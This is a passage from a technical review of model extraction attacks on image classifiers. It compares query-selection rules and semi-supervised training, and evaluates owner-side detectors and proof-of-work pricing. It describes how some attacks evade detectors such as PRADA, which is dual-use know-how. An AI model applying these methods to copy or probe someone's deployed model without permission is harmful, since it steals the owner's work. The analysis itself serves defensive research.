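| 250 | 53.35 | 87.98 | 70.4 |
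| 1,000 | 73.47 | 90.63 | 83.8 |
| 4,000 | 86.51 | 93.29 | 89.1 |

Ordinary training reached 86.51% here with 4,000 queries, 21 points more than Dziedzic and colleagues got from 9,000. Much of their 26-point difference could come from the network and how they trained it. In Jagielski and colleagues' comparison, MixMatch added 35 points at 250 queries and 7 at 4,000. On SVHN, it added 17 points at 250 queries and 3 at 4,000. Semi-supervised training helps, but mostly when labels are scarce.

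The two MixMatch columns differ most at 250 queries, probably because the attackers held different numbers of unqueried images. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker had all 50,000 of the victim's training images, without their labels. Dziedzic and colleagues' attacker added only as many unlabelled images as it had queried, for a total of 500 training images. Jagielski and colleagues also let the attacker see soft labels. Still, an attacker limited to a few queries seems to have good reason to collect far more images than it can query.

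The 91.7% result used 8,000 queries and another 8,000 unlabelled images. The test set has only 10,000 images, so either the two sets overlapped or some images came from elsewhere. The test set is large enough for the 4,000-query run, which reached 89.1%. In the same experiments, ordinary training reached a similar 89.6% with 30,000 queries, some of them from another image collection.

Jagielski and colleagues expected selection and semi-supervised training to complement each other, since the attacker could choose the best images to query and still learn from the rest. Dziedzic and colleagues tried this and report that active learning had "negligible effect" on the MixMatch copy's accuracy, but they give no figures and don't say which rules or budgets they tested. At 8,000 queries the copy's accuracy was already within four points of the victim's, so there was little left to gain, but there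 was much more room for improvement at 250. Selection may have helped so little because MixMatch needs typical labelled images to make good guesses about the others, and uncertainty rules favour unusual ones.

The gain from semi-supervised training is also smaller on harder tasks. Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 ImageNet images to query a 1,000-class classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. The substitute learned to copy the victim's labels and to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no labels. Adding the rotation task raised the top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the five most probable predictions) of a 200-layer substitute from 84.81% to 86.17%, but left that of a 50-layer substitute almost unchanged.

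### K-center against commercial services

Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, tested greedy k-center on commercial services that recognise emotions in photographs of faces. They used 80% of a public face dataset as the attacker's pool and measured the extracted model's agreement with the victim on the other 20%. Nobody outside the companies knows what data the victims were trained on, so the pool matches the task and the test images but may not match the training data. The services returned full confidence scores. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement k-center gained or lost relative to random queries, calculated from the reported averages.

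| Service and pool | 1,024 queries | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, RAFDB | −0.29 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.80 |
| Microsoft, EXPW | −1.38 | −1.43 | −0.34 | −0.65 | −0.53 |
| Amazon, RAFDB | −1.38 | −1.04 | −0.60 | −0.76 | +0.12 |

K-center did better than random in 4 of the 15 comparisons and was half a point worse on average. Its worst results came with the fewest queries. Liang and colleagues suggest that the copy learned useful features for faces only after it had used most of its query budget. By default their copies start from random weights, so the first distances would come from a network that had seen only a few hundred faces. At the other end, 8,192 queries is about two-thirds of the RAFDB pool, which leaves the rule little choice.

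They conclude that active learning is not worth recommending for real attacks. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only k-center. Still, their test is the most realistic one of any of the four rules on problem-domain data, and k-center did poorly.

MixMatch did better on the same kind of services, raising agreement by an average of 1.1 and 1.4 points on Microsoft's and 5.9 points on Amazon's. Liang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to Jagielski and colleagues having used a one-layer network, but that network was a Wide-ResNet-28. A more likely reason is that Liang and colleagues paired each labelled batch with only one unlabelled batch of the same size.

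An attacker who wants the copy for reconnaissance may prefer ordinary training to MixMatch. With 2,048 queries to Amazon's service, MixMatch raised agreement on ordinary photographs from 59.7% to 62.3% but lowered agreement on adversarial examples from 18.6% to 15.7%. Liang and colleagues think blending images smooths the copy's decision boundaries, so the copy misses sharper bends in the victim's boundaries.

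### Does the attacker's data do most of the work?

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that reported extraction attacks succeed mainly because of the data the attacker already has. They describe an attacker by its in-distribution data, its other data and its policy for choosing queries. Published attacks tend to differ in all three, so a good result may not be evidence that the policy helped.

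The baseline attacker holds a random part of the victim's training set, queries all of it without any selection rule, and trains a copy on the answers. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.09%, compared with the victim's 95.54%. On MNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 77.85% and 81.94% at the same fractions, compared with the victim's 83.64%.

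Shafran and colleagues then let the attacker add queries from other sources, such as random noise, photographs from other datasets and synthetic images. The added queries helped an attacker who had little in-distribution data. On CIFAR-10, they improved results by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

Out-of-distribution queries can help only if the victim's behaviour on them reveals something about its behaviour on the real task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a boundary that is a straight line through the origin, where the attacker cares only about the middle stretch. Two queries anywhere along the line are enough to locate it. If the owner adds a bend at each end, the middle stretch doesn't change, but the attacker doesn't know where it is and so has to learn the bends too. That takes at least six queries,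 and at least ten with more bends.

Shafran and colleagues built a modified victim that returns the original classifier's true output when that classifier is confident about an input. Otherwise it returns a plausible but false set of probabilities, consistent enough for a copy to learn. Attackers who relied on other data then did about as well as the baseline attacker, or worse, although the effect was weaker for some of the text queries. The selection rules weren't tested against this victim, but the entropy and gap rules would probably suffer, since they favor the kind of input that gets false answers.

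In a further experiment, Shafran and colleagues trained the baseline copy on the victim's soft labels, on its hard labels and on the dataset's true labels. All three versions reached nearly the same accuracy at nearly the same speed. They conclude that the victim is just a labelling oracle, a source of labels the attacker could have bought elsewhere. Soft labels did help attackers with very little data. For an attacker with 1% of the training set and a supply of noise images, they raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the training set, the gain was 1.25 points.

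This comparison was almost bound to end in a tie because the baseline attacker queries images from the victim's own training set. A modern network usually reproduces nearly all the labels it trained on, so the victim's hard labels would be almost identical to the true labels. A fairer test would use new images, or a victim trained on data beyond that dataset. Jagielski and colleagues had already run the second kind of test with the classifier trained on Instagram images. Using a tenth of ImageNet, a 200-layer copy reached a top-5 accuracy of 84.81% when trained on the victim's labels and 83.50% when trained on ImageNet's own. This modest advantage shows that a strong victim's labels can be more useful for training than the dataset's own.

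Even a victim that serves only as a source of labels can be worth attacking if its queries are cheap. Shafran and colleagues price human labels at $0.04 each on an Amazon service, or $2,400 for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who needs only 3,000 labels would pay $120. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on Amazon's prediction service cost about $0.0001 per query, so 3,000 labels would cost about $0.30. That was a 2016 price for a very simple model, so the saving today could be much smaller. Shafran and colleagues accept that a victim may be the cheapest source of labels in fields such as medicine, where human experts are expensive.

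Task accuracy is also the wrong measure for an attacker who wants the copy to agree with the victim. Even if true labels are cheap, a copy trained on them can't learn the victim's mistakes.

The broader claim about data is better supported. In Dziedzic and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 copy reached 54.2% accuracy with 9,000 hard-label queries drawn from CIFAR-100 and 65.7% with the same number of in-distribution queries. On SVHN, 24,000 ImageNet queries gave 87.6% and 24,000 in-distribution queries gave 95.6%. Both comparisons used random selection, so the gains of 11.5 and 8 points came from using in-distribution images. Few of the gains from ranking a public pool are that large.

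But this is little evidence on whether an attacker who has an in-distribution pool should rank it. Shafran and colleagues compare policies that differ in the source of the data, and they don't test any of the four rules within a source. On selection, they cite general active learning research, in which the best methods improved results on CIFAR-10 by up to 7% with 5% of the dataset labelled and up to 5% with 10% labelled.

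### When does selection beat random queries?

General active learning experiments are useful here because they use in-distribution pools. They take labels from a dataset instead of a victim model, but the victim's labels mostly match the dataset's for natural images in the victim's domain.

*The Speed-up Factor* measures a rule by how many labels it needs to reach a given performance, divided by how many random selection needs:

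$$s(p)=\frac{x_{\text{rule}}(p)}{x_{\text{random}}(p)}.$$

Despite the name, a smaller factor is better. A factor of 0.7 means the rule needs 30% fewer labels than random selection, and 1.1 means it needs 10% more. The paper tested different seed sets, batch sizes and kinds of training, starting from a default of 20 seed labels, batches of 20 and a pretrained network in which only the last layer is trained. With these defaults the factor was above 1, so random selection needed fewer labels.

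Other work has found similar results. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on ecological data such as sound recordings, calls random selection the most important baseline. It warns that rules can do no better than random, or worse, when the seed set is too small, when batches are large, or when the data change between training and use. In one experiment it describes, researchers compared seven rules on long environmental recordings, and the gap rule was the only one that never beat random selection. In another, a rule based only on diversity gave no speed-up (a factor of exactly 1.0).

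*BoSS* (2026) compares selection methods at three budget levels on several image datasets. At low budgets the differences were large. K-center and random selection were among the weak methods, and those that did well were more elaborate than any of the four rules. At medium budgets the gap rule was moderately better than random selection. At high budgets performance levelled off and the differences between methods shrank.

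This pattern may explain why Dziedzic and colleagues' curves show so little difference between the rules and random queries. Their attacker starts with 1,000 labels, or about 100 per class, and continues until it has queried most or all of the pool. Selection could help more if the attacker has 100,000 in-distribution images and can query only a few thousand. But an attacker with that many images could also gain the most from semi-supervised training.

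**Seed set and number of classes.** A seed set that is large enough for ten classes can be far too small for a thousand. If $K$ classes are equally common and the attacker draws $n$ random seeds, the expected number of classes with no example at all is about

$$K\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

On average, twenty seeds miss about 1.2 of ten classes. A thousand seeds miss about 368 of a thousand classes, and the first substitute's uncertainty about those classes will mean very little. With 1,000 seeds and ten classes, the expected number of missed classes is practically zero, so missing classes can't explain the weak results on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. Rare classes make the problem worse, but a rule can also gain more from them once it has found a first example, as Lewis and Gale's results on news headlines showed.

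Standard datasets contain few near-copies, so tests on them don't show how near-copies hurt the uncertainty rules and favor k-center. On Kim and Shin's repeated digits, k-center beat random selection, while an uncertainty method ended slightly below random selection. A real in-distribution pool, such as video frames of road signs, may be closer to those digits than to a standard dataset. Random selection also wastes queries on duplicates, so removing near-copies before the attack would help every method and might reduce k-center's advantage.

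Rules that depend on distances or probabilities from an early substitute should improve if the substitute starts from a good pretrained network. *BoSS* used features from DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without labels, but k-center was still weak at low budgets. Good features also help random selection, because a copy that already separates the classes well needs fewer labels, however the queries are chosen.

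The best rule may depend on the features. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) trains a simple classifier on text embeddings from large language models, retraining it from scratch over 20 rounds of selection, and argues that the quality of the embeddings determines which selection strategy succeeds. An attacker who switches to a better pretrained network therefore can't assume the old ranking of the rules still holds. To check, the attacker would have to run several rules against the same victim, which could easily add more queries than the best rule saves.

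## Can the model's owner detect or charge for selected queries?

The owner of a victim model can see every query an account sends and everything the model computes in response, but not the attacker's pool, substitute model or selection rule. The owner has to distinguish extraction from ordinary use on that evidence alone, and can then raise an alarm, block the account, distort the answers or make them more expensive.

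### PRADA: distances between a client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed an early detector for attacks on deep networks. It ignores whether any single query looks suspicious and measures how each client's queries relate to one another. When a client sends an image $x_i$, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier image that the victim put in the same class:

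$$d_i=\min_{j<i,\ f(x_j)=f(x_i)}\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

To save memory, PRADA compares each image with only some of the earlier ones. The distance between two random points in a bounded space is close to normally distributed, so Juuti and colleagues expect an honest client's distances to form a bell curve. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. The test gives a score between 0 and 1, which is lower for data that look less normal. PRADA raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold set by the owner.

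PRADA works well against attacks that start from a few real images and then query altered versions of them. The attacker controls the size of each alteration, so many of the distances are nearly equal, which adds a spike to the bell curve. In tests by Juuti and colleagues, PRADA flagged one such attack after 120 queries to a digit classifier and 430 to a traffic-sign classifier, almost as soon as the altered images began. In their tests of ActiveThief, Pal and colleagues also ran PRADA against this attack and detected it after 210 queries on MNIST, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on traffic signs.

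PRADA raised no alarm against ActiveThief, even after 30,000 queries. Pal and colleagues report this result for DeepFool followed by k-center and say that the other rules did similarly. The rules send unaltered natural photographs, so the queries include no series of near-copies at a fixed distance, and the histogram of distances stays roughly normal. The rules rank photographs by the substitute's predictions or by their distance from its boundary, and neither is closely related to how far apart the chosen photographs are in pixels. PRADA also never compares queries with the victim's training data, so a traffic-sign classifier could receive thousands of photographs of dogs and furniture without an alarm, as long as the distances between them were roughly normally distributed.

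In later tests, natural images chosen without any of the four rules also evaded PRADA, though not always. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. With a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted 95.5% of the attack queries. It did much better when the attack sent indoor scenes to a flower classifier, accepting only 17.7% of them.

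Honest clients can also send queries with an unusual pattern of distances. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car approaching road signs with 207 series of 30 photographs, each series showing one sign from a decreasing distance. Photographs within a series are very similar and those from different series are not, so the distances between queries fit a normal distribution less well than usual. A threshold low enough to avoid false alarms on the traffic-sign classifier missed one of the four attacks they tried. A stricter threshold caught all four but set off many false alarms on the road-sign series. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable enough to deploy everywhere.

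### VarDetect: comparing queries with the training data

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces VarDetect, which measures how far a user's recent queries are from the victim's training data. The owner first trains a variational autoencoder on the victim's training images and noisy copies of them. This network compresses each image into 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its training objective pushes the original and noisy images into separate regions of the compressed space. The owner needs no examples of real attacks to train it.

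VarDetect then keeps each user's last 100 queries and compares their compressed versions with those of the training images. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\text{MMD}(A,B)=\Big\|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\phi(a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\phi(b)\Big\|,$$

where $A$ is the user's queries, $B$ is the training data, and $\phi$ is a transformation chosen so that groups with different distributions have different averages. VarDetect raises an alarm when the MMD exceeds a threshold. One strange photograph in a hundred hardly changes the average, so an honest user can send the occasional outlier.

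Pal and colleagues tested several VarDetect thresholds on classifiers of clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. They simulated two kinds of honest user. One sent images from the classes the victim classifier was trained on, and the other sent images from related classes it wasn't trained on, such as other traffic signs. A threshold of 0.5 flagged all the attacks and neither kind of honest user. At 0.25, users with unfamiliar clothing or traffic signs also set off alarms. At 1.0, VarDetect missed ImageNet queries to the traffic-sign and house-number classifiers. The results show only whether an alarm occurred, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

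Pal and colleagues also let VarDetect block attackers automatically and measured the accuracy of the copies. The table gives the results as percentages for random selection, three of the four rules and the combined rule, all with ImageNet pictures. The undefended copies used 100,000 queries.

| Selection | Clothing: undefended | Blocked | Traffic signs: undefended | Blocked | House numbers: undefended | Blocked |
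|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.64 | 9.96 | 85.69 | 7.40 | 81.93 | 15.42 |
| Entropy | 83.15 | 9.99 | 83.93 | 6.02 | 82.43 | 12.50 |
| K-center | 82.25 | 10.00 | 86.60 | 5.76 | 82.76 | 15.33 |
| DeepFool | 79.30 | 10.02 | 85.42 | 7.59 | 79.07 | 11.90 |
| DeepFool, then k-center | 80.77 | 12.24 | 84.45 | 6.74 | 82.49 | 15.67 |

Copies this poor imply that VarDetect blocked every attack early, although these figures are not detection rates. It blocked random queries as effectively as selected ones, which suggests that it responds to the pool and not to the selection rule. An owner worried about attacks that use public pictures therefore doesn't need to know how the attacker ranks them. That may not hold for an in-distribution pool. VarDetect is meant to accept images of the victim's own classes, and Pal and colleagues did not test whether it would detect an attacker who chose the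 ones the victim is uncertain about.

The experiment's blocking threshold is 0.25 in the text but 0.5 in the table's caption. The combined rule's undefended accuracy on traffic signs and house numbers is also about ten points higher in another table. Neither inconsistency affects the conclusion that blocking ruined the copies.

The undefended runs are also a second test of DeepFool and the other rules on public pictures. Averaged over the three victims and five budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, k-center beat random selection by 3.2 points of accuracy, DeepFool by 2.5, entropy by 1.7 and the combined rule by 3.7. The results varied widely around these averages. Entropy gained 5.2 points on clothing but lost 3.2 on house numbers. Being blocked lowered the attacker's accuracy by between 67 and 81 points.

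### Detecting queries that are hard to classify

The entropy, gap and DeepFool rules select inputs that are hard for the substitute to classify, so an owner might look for accounts whose queries are unusually hard for the victim. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) defines hardness by how late in training the victim's prediction stopped changing. The owner saves copies of the victim at several points during its training and runs each query through all of them. The copies are numbered from 0, and a query's hardness is the number of the first copy after which the predicted class never changes.

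Suppose five copies, numbered 0 to 4, classify an image as deer, cat, frog, frog and frog. The prediction settles at copy 2, so the hardness is 2. An image that every copy classifies as a frog has a hardness of 0. The owner can compute hardness for any query because the calculation doesn't require the true class.

HODA keeps a histogram of query hardness for each user and compares it with the histogram for ordinary in-distribution images. The distance between them is one minus their correlation. The owner draws 40,000 random sequences of ordinary images and sets the threshold to the largest distance any of them produces. The table shows the percentages of attacks detected and benign sequences wrongly flagged on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

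| Detector | Queries observed | Altered real images | CIFAR-100 photographs | TinyImageNet photographs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100 | 0.66 | 16.58 | 0.15 |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100 | 73.82 | 100 | 0.13 |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 100 | 93.82 | 93.86 | 0.01 |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 |

VarDetect does much worse here with 100 queries than in its own tests. This may be because CIFAR-100 photographs resemble CIFAR-10 ones more than ImageNet pictures resemble traffic signs. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also set VarDetect's threshold by their own method, which may also have lowered its performance. HODA needs 5 or 11 predictions per query, while the other two need one, but the model copies that make them can run in parallel, and HODA stores only a few integers for each user.

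The attacks on natural images in this table use none of the four selection rules, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues assume that attackers have little or no in-distribution data. But HODA could plausibly detect uncertainty-based selection from an in-distribution pool too. In their experiments, the hardest CIFAR-10 images lie mostly at the borders between clusters of classes, and the victim misclassifies them more often. An uncertainty rule would favour these images if the substitute's boundaries were close to the victim's. Greedy k-center spreads its choices more widely, so its histogram might look more ordinary.

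The victim's confidence in its top class is a measure of hardness that takes less computation. Mei and colleagues also tested this measure, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries. The threshold let through 34% of CIFAR-100 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the honest images came from STL-10, a different collection with mostly the same classes, it let through 58%. Honest users rarely have images from exactly the same source as the victim's training data, so the second figure is probably closer to what an owner would see.

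### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Mei and colleagues' defence, D-ADD, assesses an account by its last 16 or 32 queries. It groups them by predicted class, then compares the mean and spread of each group's internal features with those of the victim's training images in that class. Because the comparison is made within each class, a customer who sends images from only three of ten classes doesn't look suspicious for omitting the other seven. D-ADD also moves each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the victim assigns high probability, which compensates for harmless differences in background or resolution.

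When the honest queries were digits or photographs from a different collection, D-ADD's detector let through between 2.0% and 5.8% of attack queries, again at a threshold that accepted 95% of honest ones. The detector adds less than five milliseconds to each response, and users get a random label for any query it flags. At this threshold, one honest query in twenty would get a random label, although the owner can choose a more lenient setting.

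The test attacks used surrogate datasets rather than the four selection rules. Mei and colleagues assume that honest queries are generally more like the training data than an attacker's. Like Shafran and colleagues, they argue that someone with enough in-distribution data doesn't need to extract the model. That argument doesn't hold for an attacker who wants a model that agrees with the victim's.

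*T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking models, notes that defences that alter a model's answers usually rely on the same assumption, and that identifying malicious users is difficult in practice. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes ADAGE, a defence for graph models that monitors the diversity of queries across sessions and blocks suspicious patterns. Greedy k-center maximises diversity, so ADAGE may detect it better than a hardness measure would. But ADAGE needs a history of queries before it can act, so it leaves the model unprotected early in an attack.

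Published tests of recent image defences against the four rules are hard to find, though ATOM trains on active learning attacks against graph models. Work on language models uses different attacks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) evaluates detectors by how well they separate extraction traffic from ordinary use. It uses separate measures for other kinds of defence because their goals differ.

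### Making each answer cost computation

Dziedzic and colleagues propose demanding extra computation from suspicious users instead of blocking them. Their defence, calibrated proof of work, makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the victim model's answer. The puzzle gets harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model, but the answer itself is unchanged.

The puzzles use HashCash, a scheme designed to deter spam and later used in Bitcoin. The server sends a string, and the user must add a suffix so that the hash of the result (a scrambled fixed-length code) starts with $k$ zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. Each additional zero bit doubles the user's work, but the server can still check a solution with a single hash.

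To set the difficulty, the server adds up the information cost of the user's queries and compares it with the expected total for an honest user who has sent the same number. If $x$ is the size of the difference, the target time for the puzzle grows as

$$f(x)=a^x.$$

Dziedzic and colleagues use $a=1.0075$, which doubles the target time for roughly every 93 additional units of $x$. They chose this value to keep an honest user's total time below twice the time without the defence. Because $x$ is an absolute difference, queries with a cost far below the expected cost also make the puzzle harder.

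### Three measures of what a query reveals

The main measure is privacy cost, which reflects how much the answer to a query reveals about the victim model's training data. To calculate it, the owner divides that data into separate parts, trains a "teacher" model on each, and has the teachers vote on the query. There are 250 teachers for digits and house numbers and 50 for CIFAR-10. The answer reveals more when the teachers disagree than when nearly all of them agree, because in that case it hardly depends on any one part of the data.

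The calculation imagines adding random noise to the votes and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. If class $i$ gets $n_i$ votes, $i^*$ is the winning class and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, this probability is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq i^*}\text{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls quickly towards zero as its input grows. With 50 teachers and $\sigma=2$, a vote of 30 to 20 gives about 0.0002, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives 0.24. A unanimous vote gives practically zero. The privacy cost increases with this probability. The users never see the vote, because the original victim still provides the answer.

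The other two measures are the entropy of the victim's predicted probabilities and the gap between the top two. The attacker's entropy and gap rules use the same quantities, but the owner computes them on the victim instead of the substitute. The owner charges more for a query with high entropy or a small gap. If the substitute were a perfect copy of the victim, each rule would pick the queries in the pool with the highest charge under the matching measure. The privacy cost also resembles an active learning method, query by committee, with the teachers as the committee. Greedy k-center and DeepFool have no direct counterpart among the owner's three measures, though the inputs near a decision boundary that DeepFool selects often have high entropy.

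Entropy and the probability gap take almost no extra time to compute, but computing the privacy cost raised the time for a batch of 64 house-number images from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues still consider the privacy cost more secure, because computing it requires the victim's training data, while anyone who receives the victim's probabilities can compute the other two measures.

All three measures distinguish public pictures from in-distribution ones. For 10,000 random queries to the digit classifier, the total entropy was 37.5 with digits and 4,367 with ImageNet pictures. The gap cost was 59.7 with digits and 4,539 with ImageNet pictures, and the privacy cost was 2,576 and 5,301 respectively. The ratio for the privacy cost is much smaller, but the exponential formula can turn a modest difference into a very large one.

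### What selected queries cost

On the digit, house-number and CIFAR-10 classifiers, queries selected from an in-distribution pool had about the same totals as randomly chosen ones on all three cost measures. One likely reason is that these classifiers are confident about nearly every in-distribution image, so even the most uncertain images add little to the total. The pools are also small enough that every method ends up sending the same images, which makes the totals equal.

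The clothing results are unclear. The paper's text says that the entropy rule cost less than random querying and attributes this to a mismatch between the substitute's uncertainty and the victim's, but the figure caption says that random queries cost less.

Dziedzic and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, where all three measures easily separated the entropy and gap rules from random querying. They plot the difference but don't state its size. ImageNet has far more images and classes, so a rule can choose from a larger number of uncertain inputs. An owner with a large, difficult task may therefore be able to charge for selected queries, even though an owner of a digit classifier can't.

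On the small tasks, the source of the data matters more than the selection rule. The table shows the total time in seconds for random queries when the privacy cost determines the difficulty of the puzzles.

| Victim and number of queries | Without puzzles | In-distribution, with puzzles | Public pool, with puzzles | Slowdown for public pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 21,283 | 289 times |
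| SVHN, 24,000 | 833.3 | 859.4 | 33,413 | 40 times |
| CIFAR-10, 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | 23,921 | 161 times |

The public pool is CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 victim and ImageNet for the other two. The paper describes the slowdown as up to 100-fold, but its figures range from 40-fold to almost 290-fold. It gives no timings for public pictures chosen by the entropy or gap rule. Those would presumably take at least as long as random ones if the substitute's uncertainty is a fair guide to the victim's.

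The delays are less impressive in absolute terms. The digit attack takes about six hours instead of a little over a minute, and an attack with 30,000 CIFAR-100 queries takes about a day. That would discourage a casual attacker, but probably not a company trying to copy a valuable model. In another version, the training examples nearest to the query vote in place of the teachers, and the same 30,000 queries take more than three days. The owner can also make the puzzles harder, as long as this doesn't slow honest users too much.

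### Honest users with hard queries

Dziedzic and colleagues assume in their measurements that an honest user sends random in-distribution images. Queries from these users took between 3% and 23% longer in the table above. Real customers may send less typical images. A hospital might use a paid classifier only for scans that its own staff find ambiguous, and a car maker might send mostly photographs taken at night or in snow. The entropy and gap measures would make these customers wait longer than others, and for the answers least likely to be right. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting upper and lower limits on the expected cost if honest users differ a lot, but a range wide enough for the hospital would also shorten the delay for an attacker who selects queries.

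The false-alarm rates for detectors have a similar weakness. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulate honest users with images from the victim's own test set, sent in random order, and set HODA's threshold with other images from the same set. They report that HODA still performs decently when honest users send images from a different collection. An honest user who sends only difficult images is a harder case, because HODA measures how difficult the images are.

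Even with a low false-positive rate, many of the accounts a detector flags can be innocent if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 honest accounts and ten attackers, and a detector catches every attacker but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. It will flag ten attackers and ten honest accounts, so half of the flagged accounts will be innocent. If the detector repeats its test as new queries arrive, the honest customers who send the most queries will face the most false alarms.

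The harm from wrongly flagging an honest user depends on how the owner responds. Pal and colleagues expect a security team to investigate VarDetect's alarms and consider retraining the detector with the images of any user who turns out to be honest. D-ADD gives a wrongly flagged customer random labels, which could be dangerous in medicine or driving. Proof of work delays the correct answer, which is safer for a hospital but could make the service useless to a moving car.
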